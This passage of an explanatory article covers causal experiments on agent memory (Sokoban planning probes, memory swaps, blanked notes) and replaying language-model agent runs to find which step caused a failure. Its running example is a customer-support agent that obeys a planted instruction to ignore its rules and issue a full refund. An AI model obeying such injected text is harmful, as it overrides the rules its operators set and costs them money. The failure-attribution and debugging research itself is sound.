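| Longer walk, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Longer push, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Longer push, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits also produced the long route in about 30% of cases in five of the six comparisons, so a 30% success rate with trained probes would not have been evidence of a plan.

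A further test is more convincing, because a damaged network might take a detour by accident but is unlikely to solve puzzles that it otherwise fails. The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent normally blocks a corridor by pushing a box into its entrance. The agent solved none of these levels unless it was made to stand still for a few steps first, which gave the network more time to compute. Some edits to the planned route let it solve such levels without the extra time. Edits that changed only the box's route in the second layer did no better than random ones.

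### Information that predicts actions but hardly affects them

Bush and colleagues tested their edits on hand-made levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used 24,000 test points from difficult standard levels. They also made a more precise edit, the smallest change to the memory h that raises the output of a probe with weights p to a chosen value α:

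```
h_edited = h + p × max( 0, α − p·h ) / |p|²
```

The researchers measured how well each probe predicted the future and how often an edit based on it changed the agent's action as intended. The prediction score, F1, has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed and false predictions.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
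| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The plan for the boxes strongly affects what the agent does. The success rate for box directions rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted the edit as a success if any worked without getting the box stuck. Information about the next box predicts behaviour fairly well, but editing it rarely changes anything.

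A low score could mean that the policy doesn't use the information, or that the edit missed the place where it is stored. Later work suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right for the agent's own route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the network's 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square, and found that 59 directly represented planned paths. Editing the channels for the agent's route worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% for the earlier probe. The researchers concluded that the probes had mixed the channels that hold the plan with others that were only correlated with it. The 53.2% may understate the channels' effect, because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was.

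The most successful edits, at 99.7%, changed channels that hold the next action just before the network outputs it. This is almost the same as overriding the action, so it isn't evidence of planning. The 86.3% success rate for edits to channels that hold the boxes' paths is more informative.

The 2025 study also tested whether the agent needs the plan it carries from step to step. The researchers erased what certain channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network refill them from an observation and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the larger number of channels did not explain the difference, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the proportion fell by 41.3%.

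They then traced how the network builds its plan:

1. The observation starts short path segments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. The network's weights extend these segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase dead ends.
4. Where a box could move in several directions, the strongest direction suppresses the others.

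This account predicts which of two paths the agent will choose. To test it on one level, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the starting memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the agent chose the longer path. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter path was two squares short, it chose the shorter. The board was the same in both tests, so the stored plan determined the choice. The agent usually takes short routes because the network completes them first.

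The researchers found the main parts of this mechanism in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. The evidence still comes from one type of network playing one game, and it does not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Changing memory and environment separately and together

A fuller experiment changes the environment alone, the memory alone, and then both. In the drawer search, the experimenter needs two histories: one in which the robot opened the top left drawer and found it empty, and one in which it never opened that drawer. The procedure is:

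1. Save the environment and the memory from each history just before the decision of interest.
2. Start the policy from all four combinations of environment and memory.
3. Record the next action, then let each run continue and record the outcome.
4. Repeat with other pairs of histories and, if chance plays a part, with several random seeds.

A policy adds its current observation to its memory before it acts, so a copied m_t would already contain the view from the environment it was copied from. The experimenter should instead combine the environment state w_t with the earlier memory m_(t−1) and let the policy observe as usual. If the policy stores its own actions, the last action should come from the same history as the memory.

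The table shows what four kinds of policy would do. "Moves on" means the robot goes to another drawer, and "returns" means it goes to the top left one.

| Drawer | Stored image | Uses only the image | Uses only the current view | Either is enough | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Present | Moves on | Moves on | Moves on | Moves on |
| Shut | Present | Moves on | Returns | Moves on | Returns |
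| Open | Absent | Returns | Moves on | Moves on | Returns |
| Shut | Absent | Returns | Returns | Returns | Returns |

If nobody else touches the drawers, ordinary runs produce only the cases in the first and last rows, where all four policies behave identically. Shutting the drawer is not enough to identify the policy either, because the robot then moves on whether it uses only the image or treats either source as enough.

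One number summarises whether the two sources work independently. Let Y be 1 if the robot moves on and 0 if it returns, and take the first row as the starting point:

```
interaction = Y(both changed) − Y(environment changed) − Y(memory changed) + Y(neither changed)
```

The interaction is 0 if the robot uses only one source, −1 if either is enough, and +1 if it needs both. The interaction is also 0 in the earlier heating example, where the two routes cancelled, because their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects.

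The policy's next action after an intervention shows how it used the environment and its memory at that moment. The later outcome shows the intervention's total effect, because memory and environment keep influencing each other after the first step.

### Swapped histories and blanked notes

Recent studies apply parts of this design to larger systems. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), researchers replaced a robot policy's history with one from a run that had the opposite target, keeping the current input and the rest of the policy's state the same. They chose when to make the swap without looking at the outcome. As a control, they also replaced the policy's history with itself, which should have no effect unless the replacement itself disturbs the policy.

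Swapping the history can alter the robot's movement slightly without changing where it goes. In one pair of runs, the two paths differed but followed the same branch of the task. A change in movement alone is therefore not enough to show that memory guides the choice of target. If it does, the opposite history should send the robot to the other target. The researchers also deliberately damaged the policy's memory, and the policy succeeded again when they restored it.

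*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) sets a similarly strict standard for language-model agents. The model must choose one of six action codes. Before it answers, the researchers decide which code it should choose when a memory or another decisive fact changes, and they keep that target out of the prompt. The model passes if it switches to the target code when the decisive fact changes and keeps its original choice when only an irrelevant cue changes.

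Agents on long tasks often save notes in files because their context window can't hold everything. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tests whether the content of such notes matters. Just after an agent's context was first replaced, the researchers split the run into three copies. One kept its notes, one had blank notes, and one received notes of similar length from a different task in the same environment. The task state and all other files were the same in all three copies.

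Blank notes reduced average success by 14.1 percentage points, and notes from the wrong task reduced it by 11.5. Both reduced success in all four environments. Since the two reductions were similar, most of the notes' benefit must have come from information about the specific task.

The notes are traces in the environment. The experiment was informative partly because the agent's context had just been replaced. Earlier in the run, the context might still have contained the same information, so blanking the files might have had little effect.

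### When the next observation undoes an edit

An edit to memory lasts only until the policy overwrites it. In the earlier temperature example, the memory keeps half its old value at each step, so only 3% of an edit remains after five steps. In the Sokoban network, each new observation removes the move just made from the stored plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that when they stopped writing a poor plan into the memory, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. In the levels with two routes, Bush and colleagues repeated their edits to the short route at every step.

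If editing the policy's memory doesn't change its decision, the decision may not depend on that memory, or the edit may have disappeared before the decision. The experimenter can check whether the edit lasted by comparing the memory in edited and unedited copies of the run at each later step. If the difference disappears before the decision, the experimenter can repeat the edit or change the environment to match it.

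Repeating an edit changes the question, however. A single edit measures the effect of having one piece of information at one moment. A repeated edit measures the effect of keeping that information in place even when new observations contradict it. (A controller that cancels an outside intervention causes a similar problem, but here the correction takes place inside the policy.)

When an experimenter changes the environment, the memory stays fixed only until the policy's next observation. To keep it fixed for longer, the experimenter has to write the original memory back at every step, and the result then no longer shows how the policy would normally adapt.

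### Memory states that no history produces

Bush and colleagues found that weak edits had little effect. Very strong edits were less successful than moderate ones, probably because they put the network into states that never occur in normal use. Editing more squares along the long route helped when the edits were weak but did harm when they were strong. Taufeeque and colleagues found in their 2024 tests that strong edits could make the agent act at random.

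The experimenter should therefore try several strengths and compare each edit with a random one of the same size. It also helps to predict a specific result, because a damaged network may well act differently but is less likely to solve the level by exactly the intended route.

As with altered histories, it is often better to use memory from a real run. In the maze, the experimenter could take the recurrent agent's memory from a run with a sand cue and put it into a run with a grass cue. The control would be to put in memory from another run with a grass cue. Both swaps introduce memory from a different run, but only the memory from the sand run should reverse the turn.

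Even then, the combination of memory and environment may be unusual. For example, an agent beside the left wall would rarely have a memory from a sand run, because the sand cue normally leads it to the right wall. The experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing runs in which the agent was in nearly the same place.

Changes to the environment can also create unfamiliar situations. Pushing the maze agent without memory to the opposite wall was a good test because the agent regularly went there when given the other cue. If the researchers had pushed it somewhere it never went, it might have failed only because the place was new.

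### Several copies of the same information

Two parts of a policy's memory can hold the same information, as the stored image and the open drawer can. The Sokoban network uses some channels for moves in the next 10 steps and others for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. It also spreads the plan across layers. Each operation moves information by only one square, so using several layers lets the plan grow faster. Taufeeque and colleagues suggested in 2024 that some of their edits failed because the edits changed one square and left contradictory information on others.

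Language-model agents often have such copies. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) describes agents that operate graphical interfaces and keep a separate, structured memory. During training, the researchers switch this memory on in some runs and off in others, but the agent can always see its earlier observations, actions and reasoning. Comparing the runs shows what the structured memory adds to the rest of the context, so the researchers can reward the agent for using the memory only when the benefit outweighs the overhead. The comparison would be a poor test of whether the agent uses the information at all.

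*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the value of a set of stored memories as the average quality of the agent's response when those memories are forced into its context. There are too many sets to test, so the method estimates the contribution of individual memories. If two memories contain the same fact, these estimates may make both look worthless.

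To test for copies, the experimenter can edit all the suspected places at once and then restore each one on its own. If the original action returns every time, each copy is enough by itself to produce it. A large edit is more likely to cause general damage, so the experimenter should compare it with an edit to the same number of unrelated units.

### Information that the policy does not use

Probes can also predict what language-model agents will do without showing why. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that probes of a language-model agent's internal state could predict whether it was about to compress its memory or recall something from it. The probes scored 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from observable facts, such as context length, scored 0.758 and 0.549. The internal state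 therefore contains extra information about the coming decision, but the paper notes that this does not identify what causes the decision.

Comparing a probe of the memory with a probe of the observation alone, as Bush and colleagues did, shows whether the memory makes the information easier to read. To find out whether the policy uses that information, the experimenter has to edit it in the memory and check that the action changes in the predicted direction. If the action doesn't change, the policy may still use the information, because the edit may have faded, missed the right place, or left a second copy intact elsewhere.

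A positive control checks whether the test can detect dependence on memory. The experimenter applies the same procedure to a policy that is known to depend on its memory, such as the recurrent maze agent. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot systems that combine vision and language, points out that negative controls do not by themselves show that a test can detect small effects of memory content. A precise result for one comparison also cannot rule out an untested mechanism.

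An experiment with too few tests can also miss an effect of memory. If swapping the memory changes the action in 2% of situations, an experimenter who tries 100 randomly chosen situations has a 13% chance of seeing no change.

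## Replaying a run from an earlier step

When a language-model agent fails a task, its owner usually wants to know which step caused the failure. Almost everything the agent carries from one step to the next is text, so an analyst can restore the text as it stood at an earlier step, let the model choose again, and see whether the run ends differently.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The third step did the damage, but it only carried out what the agent had decided in the second. Replay can distinguish the two:

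1. Restore the exact context from which the agent chose its action at step k.
2. Change something at that step, or let the model draw its action again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, making its usual random choices.
4. Repeat this many times and record the share of runs that fail.
5. Do the same for other steps and compare the shares.

Shah's software can change a run in five ways. It can resample the action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from the chosen step on. Resampling leaves the agent and its situation unchanged, so it measures how much the outcome depended on chance from that step on.

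### What the log has to contain

The steps before k don't need to run again, because the analyst can copy them from the log. But the log must then contain what the model received as well as what it wrote. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), one benchmark showed gains of up to 76.5% in finding the source of a failure when logs included the agents' inputs and execution context. A log fit for replay contains:

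- the full context at every step, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions
- the exact model version, the sampling settings and any random seed
- every action and every tool result
- a snapshot of the environment at each step from which a replay might start
- the rule that decides whether a run has failed

People most often leave out the snapshot. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that text alone cannot restore hidden state, undo irreversible operations or return an outside service to its earlier state. If an agent deleted a file at step 4, restoring its context from step 3 does not restore the file, so the replayed agent will face a situation that never occurred in the original run. Shah avoids this problem by using simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

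Even with a perfect log, a model on a provider's servers may give different output when it is rerun. This can happen even at temperature 0, which should make the model always pick the most probable word. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting at all.

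Shah found that a model on a local machine replays exactly if it has a fixed seed and handles one request at a time. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, require similar conditions for a system meant to settle disputes over blame: fixed model weights, seeded environments, and a server that does nothing else during the replay. The last condition is needed because running requests together makes the replay inexact, even in serving modes designed to prevent this. For hosted models, they repeat the replay, give a confidence interval, and report how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

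Redrawing can still be useful when the match is poor, because redrawn actions are supposed to vary. But the redraws have to come from the same policy, and they won't if the provider has updated the model since the failure.

### How an irrelevant early step looks guilty

Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects whether the run succeeds. The agent gets that step wrong 30% of the time, and the run always fails when it does. In the recorded run, the agent got the second step wrong.

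| Replay | Steps the agent draws again | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw step 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 30% |
| Redraw step 2 | 2 and 3 | 30% |
| Redraw step 3 | 3 | 100% |

Redrawing step 1 turns a failed run into a success as often as redrawing step 2, although step 1 has no effect on anything. This happens because the agent continues from step 1 and so redraws step 2 as well. In a long run, redrawing any step before the decisive one also redraws the decisive one, so an analyst who looks for a large effect will find many candidates.

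To address this, Shah picks the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. Redrawing a later step no longer prevents the failure. Here the rule correctly picks step 2. A case this clear needs few replays. With 20 replays per step, 6 failures after redrawing step 2 give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 15% to 52%, and 20 failures after redrawing step 3 give an interval of 84% to 100%.

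The rule works less well if a late step could have corrected an early mistake. Suppose the support agent misreads the order amount at step 1 in 30% of runs, greets the customer at step 2, and checks the amount at step 3, which catches half of all mistakes. In the recorded run, the agent misread the amount and the check missed the mistake.

| Replay | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Redraw step 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% |
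| Redraw step 2 | 50% |
| Redraw step 3 | 50% |

The rule picks step 3. This is the right answer for someone looking for the last point at which the agent could have saved the run, but not for someone looking for the source of the wrong amount.

The answer can also depend on the number of replays, even when the agent and the recorded run are the same. If the check caught only 2% of mistakes, 20 redraws of step 3 would probably all fail, and the rule would pick step 1. With 1,000 redraws, about 20 would succeed, and the rule would pick step 3.

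Comparing neighbouring steps avoids both problems. The analyst takes the failure rate after redrawing from step k+1 and subtracts the rate after redrawing from step k. For the last step, the first rate is 100%, because there are no later steps to redraw and the recorded run failed. The difference is how much the recorded action at step k raised the probability of failure, given everything before it.

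| Rise in the probability of failure | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only step 2 matters | 0 | 70 points | 0 |
| Late check that catches half of all mistakes | 35 points | 0 | 50 points |

In the second case, misreading the amount raised the probability of failure from 15% to 50%, and the missed check raised it from 50% to 100%. The irrelevant steps did not change it. Each change is a difference between two estimates, so it takes more replays to measure precisely.

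### Two steps that fail only together

Now suppose that a run fails only if the agent gets both of two steps wrong, and that it gets each wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Both went wrong in the recorded run. The failure rate depends on which recorded actions the analyst keeps:

```
v(neither kept)   = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
v(step 1 kept)    = 0.3
v(step 2 kept)    = 0.3
v(both kept)      = 1
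```

The two recorded actions together raised the probability of failure by 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. But redrawing step 1 and continuing lowers it by 0.91, and redrawing step 2 lowers it by 0.70, so the two effects add up to 1.61. The differences between neighbouring steps do add up to 0.91, but they assign 0.21 to step 1 and 0.70 to step 2 because step 2 completes the failure, even though both steps contributed equally.

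Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing a joint gain among players, remove this dependence on order. They average a step's contribution over every order in which the analyst could add the recorded actions:

| Order | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 first | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Step 2 first | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

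Shah tested his estimator on this case with a third, irrelevant step added. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, totaling 0.909. He validated both of his methods on synthetic models in which he had planted the cause. These tests show that the software calculates what it should, but not how often it finds the right step in a real agent's run.

If either mistake is enough to cause the failure, redrawing both steps gives a failure rate of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. Redrawing only step 2 leaves the rate at 100%, because step 1 is still wrong, so the latest-step rule picks step 1. Each step's Shapley value is 0.245, half of the drop from 100% to 51%. Du and Chen instead give each mistake a responsibility of ½, the same score that the stored image and the open drawer received in the drawer search. When both mistakes are necessary, each gets 1, since these scores are degrees of responsibility and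 need not add up to a fixed total.

Shapley values can depend on histories that the agent would never have produced. To calculate v(step 2 kept), the analyst redraws step 1 and then forces the recorded step 2. The redrawn step 1 might ask the customer for a receipt, and the recorded step 2 might then issue a refund without one. The number of combinations also doubles with each step, so Shah samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse.

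### Redrawing an action or correcting it

Redrawing the agent's actions cannot find a mistake that the agent always makes. If the support agent obeys every planted instruction, every replay fails wherever it starts, so no step appears to have an effect. Other methods replace the action with a better one. This tests whether a different action could have made the run succeed, but not how likely the agent was to choose it.

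Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model write K corrected versions of each step. A step scores 1 if at least one version turns the failure into a success, and 0 if none does. The score can therefore rise with K. If each correction has a 20% chance of rescuing the run, a step scores 1 with these probabilities:

| Corrections tried | Probability of a score of 1 |
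|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 89% |

The researchers used three corrections per step and found that using more raised the share of repaired runs only slightly. Their method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs across four sets of tasks: school mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

A successful correction is better evidence that a failure can be repaired than that a particular step caused it. The prompt for the corrections includes the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate of individual corrections from 63% to 41% on the web-search tasks and by 6 points on medical browsing, but did not lower it on the other two sets of tasks. So some corrections relied on information that the agent did not have when it acted.

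The researchers ran code to check outcomes only for the programming tasks. For the other tasks, a language model predicted or graded the result. They also checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two browsing tasks, and 91% and 86% of those they could judge were correct.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses corrections, but to produce training data. An analyser given the right solution corrects the steps in order until a correction makes the run succeed, and that step is labelled as decisive. The researchers also insert errors into successful runs and keep those that then fail. They trained a small model on more than 2,000 labelled runs to identify the decisive step from a log.

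Both methods can attribute a failure to an irrelevant early step if the agent resamples its later actions. In the three-step example, after any harmless edit to step 1, the agent attempts step 2 again and succeeds 70% of the time. A search that tries one correction per step and stops at the first success would therefore identify step 1 as the cause of the failure in 70% of such runs. With three corrections, step 1 would get a score of 1 in 97% of them (1 − 0.3³).

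One can control for this by comparing the corrections with the same number of plain redraws at the same step. A correction matters if it rescues the run more often than a redraw does.

A third approach doesn't rerun anything. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines causal discovery, which looks for critical steps, with Shapley values for the agents involved. Shah notes that it works on static logs, so the limits described in "Inferring the direction of influence from recorded time series" apply, including false arrows from causes that nobody logged. The paper reports that acting on the method's suggestions significantly improved task success, but a suggestion can help even if it targets a step that did not cause the original failure.

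### Finding the step by reading the log

Most research on this problem has asked language models to name the decisive step without rerunning anything. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of language-model agents answering questions that often require web searches or files. Runs from the automatically generated teams have at most 10 steps, while those from the one hand-built system have 5 to 130.

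Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The correct label is the earliest "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming that the later actions are also adjusted to be correct. Taken literally, this definition makes the first mistake decisive whenever the task was still solvable at that point, even if the agent had a good chance to recover later. In the misread order amount example, the label would be step 1, while under Shah's rule it would be step 3.

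The researchers tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, or having it repeatedly choose which half of the log to search. The best method found the exact step in 14.2% of cases, averaged over both parts of the data and over tests with and without access to the right answer. Random guessing finds it in 19.1% of the short runs and 4.2% of the long ones, an average of 11.6%.

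More recent systems do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses a model to map which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. With three current models, it found the exact step in 48.9–52.7% of runs.

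Better models account for part of this progress. The original methods scored between 14.7% and 37.5% with the same three models. These figures weight all 184 runs equally, so short runs count for more than they do in the 14.2% figure. With this weighting, the best original result would be about 16.5% and random guessing would score 14.4%.

A method can agree closely with the labels without having found the cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators of a similar benchmark had a first-round agreement score of 0.64 on steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A method can also gain some of its accuracy from where the labels tend to fall in a run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was correct in 67–96% of cases in their data. On the failures whose decisive step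 they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. On other data, however, several published methods still clearly outperformed such rules.

One strict replay test used agents that served simulated customers, where success depended on the final state of a database. After each change an agent made, the researchers checked whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained a change that made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early or handed the task to a human, so there was no single harmful action to find.

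One way to get more reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 runs. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the inserted errors are easy to recognise. In two agent systems that record their reasoning, a simple classifier that saw one step's reasoning at a time picked the faulty step in 95–100% of runs. In one of these systems, the insertion left no reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. The score of roughly 76–80% that Deng and colleagues' method gets on part of this benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on natural failures.

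Reading the run is still useful for choosing which steps to replay from. Replaying from each step of a 50-step run 20 times takes as much computation as 510 full runs. An analyst who wants only the latest step with an effect can avoid much of this by working backwards from the end.

On long logs, models also tend to accept the first plausible explanation. Raj, Lee and colleagues repeatedly told a model to challenge its answer and look for unread evidence (*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, 2026). This raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1 on logs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). It did not help on the short logs in Who&When, which have a median length of 2,400 tokens, because the model had already seen most of the evidence and often changed its answer to a wrong one.

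### Why a replay is not a counterfactual

In the three-step example, step 1 appeared to cause the failure because replaying from it redrew the noise at step 2. A counterfactual keeps the noise of the recorded run. With that noise, step 2 would have gone wrong again, so changing step 1 would have left the failure rate at 100%, showing that step 1 did not cause the failure. But replays usually can't establish what the same noise would have done after a different action.

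Suppose an agent can use either of two tools, and a run fails half the time with each. Let U be a fair coin that comes up 0 or 1, and let a failure be 1. Two models fit these facts:

```
Model A     failure = U          with either tool
Model B     failure = U          with tool 1
            failure = 1 − U      with tool 2
```

In the recorded run, the agent used tool 1 and failed, so U was 1 in both models. The probability that it would have failed with tool 2 is 1 in model A and 0 in model B. But replays from the same point give a failure rate of 50% for each tool in both models. More replays would only measure the 50% more precisely, and a randomised experiment would not help either, because no run can use both tools with the same coin.

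In Déletang and colleagues' grid worlds, the simulator's code determines how each random number affects each event, so it also determines what would have happened in the simulation if an earlier step had been different. An analyst running a language model locally could also reuse the random numbers from the recorded run. But the answer would depend on how the program turns those numbers into words, and many procedures that produce the same probabilities can give different answers.

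Suppose that deleting the planted instruction changes the support agent's probabilities at one step as follows:

| | Ask for a receipt | Decline | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Without it | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The agent chose to refund, and we want to know what it would have done without the instruction. With the instruction, the probabilities of asking, declining and refunding were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Without it, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One common way to sample a choice is to lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and draw a random point on the line. If we replay the step with the same point, the result depends on the order of the options. If the order is ask, decline, refund, the recorded refund means that the point was above 0.6. Without the instruction, declining covers 0.6 to 0.8 and refunding covers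 0.8 to 1, so each has a probability of 50%. If the order is ask, refund, decline, the point was between 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent would have asked, because asking covers 0 to 0.6 without the instruction.

The Gumbel-max model draws a separate random number for each option, adds it to the logarithm of the option's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Because the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the model picks each option with exactly its given probability. For a counterfactual, the analyst works out which random numbers are consistent with the recorded choice and reuses them with the new probabilities.

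| What the agent would have done | Ask | Decline | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw, as in a replay | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Same point, order ask, decline, refund | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Same point, order ask, refund, decline | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Same Gumbel numbers | 50% | 0% | 50% |

All of these procedures generate the same behaviour in ordinary runs. The Gumbel-max model has the advantage that the order of the options doesn't matter. It also switches to another option only if the change raised that option's probability relative to the recorded one's. Deleting the instruction halved the probabilities of both declining and refunding, so a recorded refund never turns into a refusal. This restriction on switching is reasonable, but the analyst chooses to assume it, and no log or replay can show that it is true of the agent.

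Reusing random numbers is less controversial when estimating an average effect. Whichever procedure the analyst picks, each version of the run still has the right probabilities, so the average difference is unaffected. If the shared numbers make the two versions vary together, the analyst also needs fewer runs. Shah regards this as a way to isolate the effect of a single step but has not implemented it, because it is hard once the contexts diverge. For example, if one version writes an extra sentence, its hundredth random number no longer applies to the same word as in the other version.

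Replays can sometimes narrow down a counterfactual without any such choice. Suppose that 90% of replays fail when the agent issues the refund at once and 20% fail when it asks for a receipt first. Out of 100 runs with an immediate refund, 90 would fail. If the agent had asked first in those same 100 runs, 20 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Asking first would therefore have prevented at least 70 of the 90 failures, since at most 20 of those runs would still have failed, and at most 80, since only 80 runs would have succeeded. This puts the probability that asking first would have prevented a recorded failure between 78% and 89%. For the two tools that each fail half the time, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%.
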